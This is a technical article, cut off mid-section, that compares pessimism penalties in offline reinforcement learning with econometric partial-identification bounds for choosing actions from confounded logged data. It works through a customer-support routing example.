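# Partial identification as a basis for cautious AI decisions from logged data

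## Logged decisions and two kinds of ignorance

Many automated systems learn how to act from records of past decisions by people or older software, such as hospital treatment charts, shop prices and sales, and customer support cases. Training on these records is attractive where trial and error on real patients or customers could do harm, but it leaves two kinds of ignorance. First, the records are finite, so any average taken from them is a little off. Second, they contain only the results of decisions that were actually made, so some questions about the alternatives would stay open no matter how many records were collected.

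Two fields have worked on this problem. Offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains decision rules on a fixed set of past data, usually subtracts a penalty from estimates that the data support poorly. In econometrics, researchers can use partial identification to find the range of answers consistent with both the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, then choose by a stated rule. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) sets out this programme, which grew from work on treatment effects in the 1990s. Which approach is the better foundation for a cautious AI system depends a good deal on the kind of ignorance the system faces.

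### What a log contains

For example, a company might use a support assistant, a program that receives customers' technical problems and either hands each case to a person (action A) or attempts the repair itself (action B). Until now, written rules and staff judgement have together determined which action each case got, and the company has kept records of 10,000 cases. Of these, 6,000 got action A, and 3,300 (55%) were solved. The other 4,000 got action B, and 3,000 (75%) were solved. The company wants to know whether the assistant should attempt more repairs itself.

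Choices of this kind are common. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats customer support as the standard case of dividing work between a chatbot and human staff, and finds the same structure in corporate IT helpdesks and fraud screening. A similar choice arises when a service must pick one of several language models to answer a query. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) points out that records from live services are plentiful, but they contain only one model's result per query and are biased by the rule that chose the model.

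A log is a record of past situations, the actions taken in them and the outcomes observed. The logging policy is the rule, known or unknown, that chose those actions. The propensity of an action is the probability that the logging policy chooses it in a given situation. If the support log records no details about the cases, all 10,000 look alike, and the propensities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If it recorded the product and the customer's first message, each type of case would have its own propensities for A and B.

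Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what is missing from a log. Each case has two, Y(A) and Y(B). Y(A) is 1 if a person would solve the case and 0 otherwise, and Y(B) is 1 if the assistant's own repair would solve it and 0 otherwise. The log holds Y(A) only for the cases that got A and Y(B) only for the cases that got B. The success rate of a policy that always attempts the repair is the average of Y(B) over all 10,000 cases, but Y(B) was not observed for 6,000 of them.

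This notation assumes that the outcome of one case depends only on the action taken in that case, as Kallus and Zhou (2018) note in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. Real support desks can violate this assumption. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that handled some of the customer chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. They found that workers relieved of those chats gave more attention to their remaining ones. The support example leaves out such spillovers because the difficulty it illustrates arises without them.

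### One log, two worlds

B appears better by 20 percentage points in the log. Whether B is actually better depends on how the cases were divided, and at least two quite different ways of dividing them could have produced exactly these numbers.

In the random-routing world, the cases that went to B were no easier or harder than the rest, so each action would have achieved its logged success rate on the other action's cases too. B is therefore better by 20 points, and the company should let the assistant attempt more repairs.

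In the sorted-routing world, staff glanced at each case and sent the easy ones to the assistant (B) and the rest to a person (A). A would have solved 90% of the cases that B received, and B would have solved only 40% of the cases that A received. Across all 10,000 cases, A would have solved 3,300 + 3,600 = 6,900 and B would have solved 3,000 + 2,400 = 5,400, so the true success rates are 69% for A and 54% for B.

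| Cases | Random routing: A | Random routing: B | Sorted routing: A | Sorted routing: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 that got A | 55% (logged) | 75% (unseen) | 55% (logged) | 40% (unseen) |
| 4,000 that got B | 55% (unseen) | 75% (logged) | 90% (unseen) | 75% (logged) |
| All 10,000 | 55% | 75% | 69% | 54% |

The two worlds have the same logged entries and differ only in the unseen ones. Under sorted routing, A is 15 points better than B within each group of cases, yet B comes out 20 points ahead in the log because its cases were 35 points easier. That difference is the same under either action (90% against 55% for A, 75% against 40% for B). The raw comparison adds this 35-point advantage to B's true effect of minus 15 points relative to A.

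Here, the ease of a case is a hidden confounder, something absent from the log that influenced both the action and the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give an example from driving. Unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both whether a driver brakes and the chance of an accident. A system that learned from such a log could attribute accidents to braking when ice caused them.

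Mistakes of this sort have had serious consequences. Kallus and Zhou cite hormone replacement therapy, which doctors had begun to prescribe to prevent heart disease after observational studies suggested that it protected women. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. In the observational study, the therapy was associated with a 40–50% lower incidence of coronary heart disease, but investigators had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because the incidence was dangerously high. Kallus and Zhou also cite eBay, where studies of users' searches had made search advertising look effective. A randomised trial showed that much of the apparent effect was spurious, because the studies had not accounted for what users already intended to buy or their loyalty to the site.

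### Sampling error and failure of identification

The company's log holds a finite number of cases, so any estimate from it has sampling error. The usual 95% confidence interval accounts only for this error, and for the gap between B and A it runs from about 18 to 22 points. With a million cases in the same proportions, it would run from 19.8 to 20.2, because sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

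As the log grows, the interval narrows around 20 points in both worlds. That is correct under random routing, but under sorted routing the correct answer is minus 15, so the larger log only makes the company more confident in a wrong answer. This is an identification problem, which in Manski's account exists when a set of assumptions, combined with unlimited observations from a given sampling process, does not reveal the quantity of interest. Finite samples add their own imprecision. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also separates identification from sampling imprecision and stresses that identification is a logical property of a model. If two values of a quantity imply the same distribution of data, a better estimator cannot distinguish them.

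A quantity is point identified if unlimited data, combined with the assumptions made, would determine its exact value. It is partially identified if they would only narrow it to a set of values. The success rate of A on the cases that got A is point identified. The success rate of B on all cases is point identified only under an added assumption, such as random routing. Without such an assumption, the log still gives bounds on that rate.

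A simulation in Rawat's survey shows how little a large sample helps. A firm decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine, which has a hidden grade, good or bad with equal probability, drawn afresh each period. If the firm keeps a low-mileage engine, it degrades with probability 0.3 under the good grade and 0.7 under the bad one, so the true average is 0.5. Under the logging policy, however, the firm keeps the engine with probability 0.75 when the grade is bad and 0.25 when it is good. Three quarters of the logged decisions to keep therefore involve a bad grade, and the share of kept engines that degrade is 0.6. Rawat simulated twenty logs of 2,000 histories each, forty periods long, and the naive estimate averaged 0.599. When the log included the grade and the calculation adjusted for it, the estimate was 0.498.

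The company cannot tell from the log alone whether its routing was as good as random. Kallus and Zhou distinguish the recorded propensity, which is the probability of an action given what is in the log, from the true propensity, which may also depend on the potential outcome. In the support log, the recorded propensity of B is 0.4. Under random routing, the true propensity is also 0.4. Under sorted routing, it is 0.56 for the cases B would solve (3,000 of 5,400) and 0.22 for the cases it would fail (1,000 of 4,600). Computing those two values requires the unseen half of the table, so the company cannot verify the assumption that there is no hidden confounder.

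The same gap makes a standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, fail. This method divides each logged outcome by the propensity of the action taken, so that one logged case stands in for similar cases that got the other action. With the recorded propensity, B's 3,000 solved cases count as 3,000 / 0.4 = 7,500, and the estimate is 75% again. The company does not have the true propensity under sorted routing. If it did, the solved cases would count as 5,400, and the estimate would be the correct 54%.

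A small randomised experiment would settle the question, even though a million more logged cases would not. If the company assigned 1,000 new cases to A or B by coin toss, it could expect B to lead by about 20 points if the logged cases had been routed at random, and to trail by about 15 if they had been sorted, with a margin of sampling error near 6 points either way. Wang and colleagues used an experiment of this sort. On Taobao the AI agent received only standardised problems, so comparing its chats with all the others would have mixed the effect of the agent with the type of problem. Alibaba instead assigned 647 workers at random to work with or without the agent. Where the agent was in use, chats of the type it could handle were shorter, customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, and ratings fell substantially. Often, though, an experiment is too slow, too expensive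 or too dangerous, and only the log is available.

### Coverage

Confounding is easily mistaken for poor coverage, which means that the log poorly represents the situations and actions a new policy would produce. The support log has thousands of examples of each action, so coverage is ample in both worlds, but confounding remains under sorted routing. Trying rare actions more often improves coverage, but Rawat warns that it does not remove confounding. If staff choose which cases to try them on based on something the log omits, the new records will be confounded too.

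Poor coverage can produce either kind of ignorance. Suppose one in a thousand cases about disputed payments went to B. Ten thousand such cases would contain about ten attempted repairs, which is too few for a good estimate, but logging more cases would fix that. If every disputed payment went to a person, the log would contain no attempted repairs of disputed payments, however long it grew. B's success rate on those cases would then be unidentified unless some assumption allowed it to be inferred from other cases.

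### Offline reinforcement learning and reward models

The support example has one decision per case, whereas reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. At each step the system is in a state s (for the assistant, the conversation so far), takes an action a (ask a question, try a repair, hand over), receives a reward r (say, 1 when the problem is solved) and moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function Q(s, a) is the same expected sum for a system that starts in state s, takes action a and follows π from then on. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a policy of high value from a fixed log, without being able to try actions and see their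 results. Jiang and Xie (2025) observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that such data can come simply from logging a system's normal operations.

The basic theory assumes that the logging policy acted only on the recorded state. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this assumption to the field's usual learner, which picks its own actions, so none are chosen for hidden reasons. Logged human decisions may depend on information that was not recorded. Liao and colleagues therefore address confounding separately, with further sources of causal information, and use pessimism to deal with finite samples and limited coverage.

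Often there is no reward to record. Nobody can measure the quality of a paragraph the way they can check whether a printer works again, but people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's behaviour, to human feedback. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to request x, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, then train the system to earn high scores. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a request changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the scores.

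Feedback is also logged data, and it is often incomplete. In the Taobao experiment, customers rated only 17% of the chats, and whatever led them to leave a rating may also have affected the score they gave.

The support company still has to route its next case, and keeping the old routing is also a choice. It could assume that past routing was as good as random and move more work to B. But under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Without that assumption, the company's log is compatible both with B being 20 points better and with B being 15 points worse. What rule should a cautious system use to decide from such a log?

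## Pessimism penalties in offline reinforcement learning

The simplest rule for the support company is to choose the action with the highest logged average, which researchers call the greedy rule. Hidden confounders can make it pick the wrong action, as under sorted routing. The rule also favours actions with few records, even when past routing was as good as random. Most of the caution in offline reinforcement learning is a response to this second weakness.

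### Why the greedy rule favours rare actions

Suppose the company had also tried twenty experimental repair scripts on four randomly chosen cases each, and that every script would solve half of all cases. Each script has a 1 in 16 chance of solving all four of its cases, so the chance that at least one does is about 72%. The greedy rule would then rank a script with a perfect record above B's 75%, and the company would deploy a script that works half the time. Each average is unbiased on its own, but the highest of many noisy averages is often an overestimate, especially when the samples are small.

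Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the problem to a correlation between the learned policy and the errors in the estimates. The policy is learned from the same log as the estimates, so it tends to favour actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Errors in the estimated value of the best policy tend to average out, because that policy does not depend on the log. Jin and colleagues call this effect "spurious correlation". The name is easily confused with confounding, but the effect comes purely from finite samples and fades once every action has many records.

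Overestimates do more damage than underestimates when an option is chosen for its estimated value. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general upper bound on the loss from maximising an estimate instead of the true value. The bound has two parts. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice.

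They also argue that real tasks come close to this worst case. Few policies are good, and most policies have very uncertain values because the possible situations far outnumber the records. A greedy learner will overestimate some of these uncertain policies and pick one of them, which will probably be bad.

### Lower confidence bounds

For a single choice, the standard remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the logged average minus a margin for sampling error. For n independent records with outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 68 percentage points for four records and about 2 for 4,000. The lucky script drops from 100% to 32% and B drops from 75% to 73%, so B ranks first. With many actions, the analyst widens the margins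 so that all of them hold at once, but they grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions.

The main argument for this rule is short and applies to policies as well as single actions. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π and L(π) a lower bound on it, so that L(π) ≤ V(π) for every π. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises L, and let π₀ be any policy one would like to compare it with. Then:

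V(π₀) − V(π̂) = [V(π₀) − L(π₀)] + [L(π₀) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)]

≤ [V(π₀) − L(π₀)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)], because π̂ has the highest L

≤ V(π₀) − L(π₀), because L(π̂) is no higher than V(π̂).

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) set out the general argument in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*. If the chosen policy maximizes a valid lower bound L on average outcome, its loss relative to a policy π₀ is at most the amount by which L understates the average outcome of π₀. This limit does not depend on uncertainty about the other policies. If L is an estimated average minus a margin b, and the estimate is within b of the true average, the loss is at most twice the margin for π₀.

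Pessimism reduces what a log has to contain. Without it, the usual guarantees need all-policy coverage, meaning that the log represents well the situations and actions that every candidate policy would produce. That is often impossible. If an assistant chooses between two replies at each of ten turns, and every sequence of replies leads to a different conversation, there are 1,024 sequences, so in any log, at least one sequence accounts for no more than 1/1,024 of the records. With pessimism, the log only has to represent well the policy used for comparison, a condition called single-policy coverage. Even if the log covers only a fairly good policy, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy.

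However, pessimism cannot make up for a complete gap in the log. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the log never includes some situations or actions that a target policy would produce, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

### Lower bounds over many steps

In a sequence of decisions, an inflated estimate at one step carries over into the estimates for earlier steps. Pessimistic value iteration, the method of Jin and colleagues, counters this by subtracting a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger where records are scarce. The method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of each action from the log, subtracts the penalty, and limits the result to the possible range. It then chooses the action with the highest resulting value in each state and uses that value to estimate the step before.

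For example, suppose trying a repair after a clarifying question has an estimated value of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.10. The method records 0.70 and uses it as the value of what follows when it evaluates asking the question. If asking has its own penalty of 0.05 and no immediate reward, it gets a value of 0.65. Online learners often add a bonus to rarely tried actions instead of a penalty, because they can try those actions and learn from the results, which an offline learner cannot do.

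With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ(s, a) must be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next value for every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. They also give a penalty that satisfies the condition when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If each state–action pair has its own feature, this penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the log at that step. If the log covers the best policy's path well enough, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of logged sequences, apart from a logarithmic factor.

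A different approach keeps every value function that fits the log. As Jiang and Xie describe it, the learner begins with a class of candidate functions. For a given policy, it discards those that are inconsistent with the logged rewards and transitions by more than sampling error would explain. The lowest starting value among the remaining functions is the policy's lower bound, and the learner chooses the policy whose lower bound is highest. For a comparison policy π₀, the loss is at most of the order of

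V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C · ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and n is the number of logged transitions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π₀ would visit a state–action pair and how often the log contains it.

This method can avoid some of the unnecessary caution of subtracting a penalty at every point, because a single value function has to fit the whole log and so cannot take its worst value everywhere at once. In linear problems, the log only has to cover the average features of the comparison policy, whereas pessimistic value iteration needs it to cover every direction in which those features vary. The method is harder to compute, though, because finding the worst value function that fits the log is a nested optimisation. Practical versions with neural networks use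 ordinary step-by-step updates instead, which Jiang and Xie say breaks the guarantee.

Li and colleagues show that for one-step decisions with linear rewards, lower confidence bounds and the method that keeps every reward function that fits the data belong to one family. Both build a set of plausible reward functions and rank policies by their worst value across that set, and they differ only in the set's shape. These are confidence sets, which are wide because records are few. If the model is right and the records cover all the features, the sets shrink towards a single function as the log grows.

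### Staying close to the logging policy

Neural networks do not readily provide margins of error for each state and action. Many practical methods therefore penalise a policy for departing from the logging policy, on the reasoning that the values of familiar actions can be estimated more reliably. The penalty is often a multiple of the average of ln(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s)), where π is the policy being learned and π_D is the logging policy. In control tasks such as simulated robots and games, the penalty keeps the learned policy close to the actions in the data for each state.

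Buckman and colleagues show that a penalty of this kind, measured by the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, is an uncertainty penalty that measures uncertainty very crudely. It treats every unfamiliar action as if nothing were known about it, even when the log holds thousands of examples. Since the penalty does not shrink as records accumulate, the learner may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. If the penalty is set high enough, the learner imitates the logging policy. Jiang and Xie add that the common penalty can also be too weak to stop a policy from moving far outside the log, because it uses a logarithm. The same problem has appeared when developers train language models on human preferences.

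Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine published in 2020, builds the penalty into the training of the value function. Ordinary training makes Q(s, a) match the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Conservative Q-learning also minimises

α · [ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, a) over the logged actions].

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth stand-in for the highest value in the state, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions look best. The subtracted average holds up the values of actions that are common in the log. In a one-step problem with squared-error training, the result is

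Q(a) = logged average of a − α · (p(a)/π_D(a) − 1),

where p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. An action loses value if its p(a) exceeds its frequency in the log, and gains value if p(a) falls below it. Buckman and colleagues accordingly place conservative Q-learning among the methods that keep a learner near the logged behaviour.

Their experiments show both the benefits and the limits of this caution. In four simple video games, with 500,000 logged transitions each, the greedy learner did well when the logging policy had explored at random and badly when it had played nearly optimally, because the data then contained few mistakes to learn from. The pessimistic learner could imitate a near-optimal player and improve somewhat on a more exploratory one. But in the game Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, while the greedy learner was close to optimal at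 intermediate levels of exploration. In a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate proper uncertainties, a penalty based on them beat every other method.

### Proved margins and tuned coefficients

The word "pessimism" thus covers two different kinds of penalty. A Hoeffding margin, or the linear penalty of Jin and colleagues, comes with a proof that the resulting value is a lower bound with a stated probability if the model is right. Developers usually choose a coefficient such as α in conservative Q-learning because it works. Under some theoretical results, a large enough α gives a lower bound, but a developer who picks a smaller one for better performance loses that assurance. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since even the theorem of Jin and colleagues leaves a constant inside β unspecified, so users must choose its value.

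In most of machine learning, developers tune a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning the penalty coefficient this way means running each policy in the real environment, which is not allowed in the offline setting. If developers instead make the coefficient shrink as the log grows, they need a measure of uncertainty to justify the shrinkage, and they might as well use that measure directly.

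The developer could instead score each policy on part of the log held out from training. This is practical for one-step decisions, and companies use inverse propensity weighting to do it. Over many steps, the method multiplies together one probability ratio for each action in the sequence. If the logging policy chose between two actions by coin toss at each of twenty steps, evaluating a fixed policy would in the worst case require about a million times as many sequences as a simple average would.

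Evaluators based on value functions avoid this explosion but have settings that also need tuning. Jiang and Xie show that even with only two candidate value functions, one of them exactly right, the standard methods cannot identify the correct one without an additional class of helper functions. Newer selection procedures require less, but their coverage assumptions are hard to interpret. Practitioners therefore often choose a penalty that worked in a simulator or on a different task, and its coefficient has no confidence level for the present log.

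### Is pessimism the best response to finite data?

The three-line argument shows that pessimism is safe in a certain sense, but it does not show that other rules are worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this for a single choice among k actions. They assumed nᵢ independent records for action i, with true means between 0 and 1, and studied rules that choose the highest value of

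average of action i + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound, which favours uncertain actions. Each rule was scored by its expected regret, whereas a lower bound protects worst-case return.

In the worst case, all three rules are about equally good. No rule can guarantee a regret smaller than the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records for the least-tried action. Every rule in the family with α between the usual lower and upper confidence settings achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Roughly speaking, a pessimistic rule can miss the least-tried action when it is the best, and an optimistic rule can choose it when it is poor. Over all possible problems, these two mistakes can cause equally large regret.

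The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. Lower confidence bounds do well whenever the log has many records of some good action. Upper confidence bounds do well when the log has many records of every action worse than some good one, because those actions can then be eliminated. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did better when the logging policy concentrated on the best or tenth-best action and rarely tried the others, while optimism did better when the log had few records of the good actions and many of the rest.

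Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can match the best performance on every problem, even to within a constant factor. They take two mirror-image problems with two actions each. A rule that leans towards action 1 does extremely well on one problem and worse on the other, and the reverse holds for a rule that leans towards action 2. No single rule can match both. As the number of records grows, the ratio of any rule's regret to the best achievable regret grows without bound on at least one such problem.

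The result rules out the claim that pessimism is best on every problem, but it is a weak reason to distrust pessimism in practice. In the proof, the two actions' means are so far apart that every sensible rule almost always chooses correctly. With 100 records of each action, the means are 1 and 0, and the greedy rule errs less than once in a trillion logs. The ratio is large because the best achievable regret is even smaller.

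The first of two main arguments for pessimism is that it often does better than optimism. Xiao and colleagues considered a log with unlimited records for m of the k actions, chosen at random, and one record for each of the others. Their theoretical limit on regret was lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is only a half with two actions, one of them well recorded, but 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well recorded. Because the rule with the lower limit need not have the lower regret, they also ran simulations. With two actions, optimism and pessimism were each best on half the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100%.

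Optimism works well only when the log is unusual, with many bad actions and almost no good ones. Actions in a real log are not chosen at random, but if the people who chose them were at all competent, the log will contain more of the good ones, which should help pessimism further.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the rules by a weighted criterion, which divides each rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. Pessimism is optimal by this criterion up to a logarithmic factor, while the optimistic and greedy rules can do arbitrarily worse. The weighting requires small regret when the log is informative about the best action and allows larger regret when it is not. The three-line argument already gives a similar guarantee, so Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterisation of pessimism. It will persuade people who think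 that a learner should at least exploit good records when it has them.

In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) take the unweighted results as a sign that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimisation. Yet they find it useful in their own setting, where a learner acts repeatedly but sees only the rewards of another policy's actions. They use inverse propensity weighting and add a small amount to each propensity before dividing, which biases the estimated rewards downwards. This lets them guarantee smaller regret against policies that the observations cover well. Without this change, the standard analysis gives a guarantee that depends on the action the other policy tries least, whichever policy the learner is compared with.

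There is a good case for pessimism when data is finite, especially when there are many actions and the old decisions were reasonable. The support company has only two actions and thousands of records of each, so its problem is not a shortage of data.

### The support log under a lower confidence bound

In the company's log, the 95% Hoeffding margins are 2.1 points for B (the assistant's repair) and 1.8 points for A (a person). Subtracting them from the success rates of 75% and 55% gives lower bounds of about 73% and 53%, so the rule chooses B. This is correct under random routing, but under sorted routing the company loses 15 points in success rate by choosing B.

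The table shows that the choice becomes firmer as the log grows in the same proportions under sorted routing. The guaranteed maximum loss is twice A's margin, which follows from the argument for lower bounds when A is the better action.

| Logged cases | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Guaranteed maximum loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5% | 53.5% | 35 points | 15 points |
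| 10,000 | 53.2% | 72.9% | 3.5 points | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 | 54.8% | 74.8% | 0.35 points | 15 points |

The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee assumes that L(B) is no higher than B's true value, and here L(B) is 73% while the true value is 54%. Hoeffding's inequality puts the logged average close to B's success rate on the cases that staff sent to B, not to its success rate on all cases.

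Xiao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the recorded outcomes of each action are independent draws from the distribution that a future choice of that action would produce. Jin and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for sequences and call it compliance. Compliance requires that, given the recorded state and action and everything logged earlier, the reward and next state follow the same probabilities as in the environment where the new policy will act. Sorted routing breaks this condition. In potential-outcome terms, it violates the assumption that Y(A) and Y(B) are independent of the logged action, given what the log records about the case.

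The compliance assumption is easy to overlook because Jin and colleagues otherwise allow the logged actions to follow any pattern, even an adversarial one, and require no minimum coverage. They call their guarantee "assumption-free", in quotation marks, because compliance is their only assumption about how the log arose. Compliance requires that whoever chose the actions did not use unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome. Staff violate it when they choose actions based on an unrecorded judgment of how hard a case looks.

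Adding the margin instead of subtracting it does not correct the error. The upper bounds are about 77% for B and 57% for A, so the optimistic rule chooses B, as the greedy and pessimistic rules do. All three start from the same misleading averages, so the dispute over which handles small samples best is irrelevant to this error. For the same reason, methods for confounded sequences have to correct or bound the estimate itself before any penalty for finite data can be effective.

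The tuned penalties can give other answers, but for reasons unrelated to the confounding. Suppose the company penalises a policy by c times the difference between its share of repairs and the logged share of 40%. If c is below 0.2, the best policy is to attempt every repair. If c is above 0.2, the best policy is to keep the 60/40 split, which would solve 63% of cases under sorted routing. Conservative Q-learning chooses B when α is below 0.48 and A when α is above it. A high α would prevent the company's mistake, but only because A is the more common action in the log. If the company chose c or α by testing policies on held-back records, the test would favour B because those records would contain the same sorting.

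Under sorted routing, a valid lower bound for B would have to be at least 21 points below the logged average, about ten times the Hoeffding margin. The company cannot calculate the 21-point figure from its number of records because the figure depends on B's unseen outcomes.

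## Bounds on what a log leaves unknown

The support company does not know how its assistant (B) would have done on the 6,000 cases that went to a person (A). But each attempt would have either solved the case or failed, which is enough to bound B's success rate, however staff routed the cases.

### Bounds with no assumption about routing

B's success rate over all cases has a seen part and an unseen part:

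E[Y(B)] = E[Y(B) | got B] · P(got B) + E[Y(B) | got A] · P(got A).

The log supplies every term except E[Y(B) | got A], which could be anything from 0 to 1. If B would have failed in all 6,000 of those cases, its overall rate is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. If it would have solved them all, the rate is 0.30 + 0.6 = 0.90. The same steps put A's rate between 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and 0.33 + 0.4 = 0.73. Manski derives these bounds in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* by treating the unseen outcomes as missing data. For any outcome with known limits, the two bounds differ by the outcome's range times the share of cases that got another action.

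The difference B minus A is smallest when B's rate is at its lowest and A's is at its highest, which gives 0.30 − 0.73 = −0.43. The largest difference is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. Both earlier worlds fall inside this interval, with a difference of 0.20 under random routing and −0.15 under sorted routing.

The interval is 1 wide, as it would be for any log with two actions and an outcome between 0 and 1. In the support example, if A solved a case, B could only have matched it or done worse, so Y(B) − Y(A) is 0 or −1. If A failed, the difference is 0 or 1. Likewise, the difference is 0 or 1 if B solved the case, and 0 or −1 if B failed. Each case leaves a range of width 1 that includes zero, so the average does too. The lower end is −0.43 because the difference could be −1 in 4,300 of the 10,000 cases, made up of the 3,300 that A solved and the 1,000 that B failed.

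These bounds alone can therefore never show which action is better. Without the log, the difference could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The log halves the width of that range but does not determine the sign, as Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014) point out in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*. Splitting the cases by product does not help, because the same argument applies within each product. When the log contains more than two actions, the range for any pair is wider. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives its width as 2 minus the share of cases that got either action.

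Bounding an average also requires an outcome with known limits. If the company measured hours to a solution, a few unseen cases could take arbitrarily long, and the average would have no upper bound. Molinari shows that medians are less sensitive to such cases. Since 60% of cases got A, the median time under A across all cases must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the logged times for A. Only 40% got B, so the log gives no upper bound on the median time under B.

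### Identified sets and other intervals

The interval from −0.43 to 0.57 is an identified set, which has an exact definition. Let γ be a complete description of a possible world, including the unseen outcomes and the way staff routed cases, and let Γ contain every description that the assumptions allow. Each γ implies a distribution P_γ for the logged data and a value θ(γ) for the quantity of interest. If the logged data have distribution P, the identified set is

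{θ(γ) : γ ∈ Γ and P_γ = P}.

*Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) uses this definition and calls the set sharp, because every value in it is possible under the assumptions and consistent with the data. Sharp bounds are the two ends of this set. A larger set that contains the sharp set is still valid, but it includes values that the data and assumptions rule out. Molinari calls the larger set an outer region and notes that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough, for instance to show that a policy does no harm. A learner that guards against the worst value in an outer region may be more cautious than the evidence requires.

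A larger log narrows a confidence interval but not the identified set. The estimated ends of the set also have sampling error, which in the support log is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. That hardly matters compared with the set's width of 100 points.

A credible interval contains the quantity with a stated probability, given the data and a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. With enough data, the prior usually has little effect, but the log has no information about B's success rate on the cases that got A. An analyst who thinks every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for those cases, whatever the logged rates, would get a 95% credible interval of about 0.32 to 0.89 for B's overall rate, even with unlimited data. An analyst who is sure the rate for those cases is between 0.70 and 0.80 would get an interval inside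 0.72 to 0.78. Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, raises the same concern about untested treatments, where the prior keeps a substantial influence even in large samples.

In robust optimisation, an engineer chooses a set of possible values and picks the decision with the best worst case over that set. The set is often a box or ball around an estimate, because that makes the calculation easy. Suppose the company allowed each success rate to be up to 10 points from its logged average. A would lie between 45% and 65% and B between 65% and 85%, so B could never be worse. But nothing in the log justifies the figure of 10 points, and the box excludes the sorted-routing world, which is compatible with the log.

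### Assumptions that narrow the set

To learn more from the same log, the company must assume something about the unseen outcomes. One such assumption, monotone response, is that one action does at least as well as the other in every case. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine, which may fail to protect someone but is unlikely to make them catch flu. If a person would solve every case that the assistant would, B cannot be better on average, and the difference lies between −43 and 0 points. If instead the assistant would solve every case that a person would, the difference lies between 0 and 57 points. The log is consistent with both assumptions, so the sign of the difference depends entirely on which one the company chooses. Both are false if each action handles some cases better, for example if the assistant is more reliable at resetting accounts and people are better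 at unusual faults.

Monotone selection is an assumption about how staff divided the cases. Suppose the company is confident that the assistant got cases that were on average at least as easy, under either action, as those that went to a person. Then:

1. A would have solved at least 55% of the cases that got B, so A's overall rate is at least 55%. Its upper bound is still 73%.
2. B would have solved at most 75% of the cases that got A, so B's overall rate is at most 75%. Its lower bound is still 30%.
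3. The difference B minus A therefore lies between 30 − 73 = −43 and 75 − 55 = 20 points.

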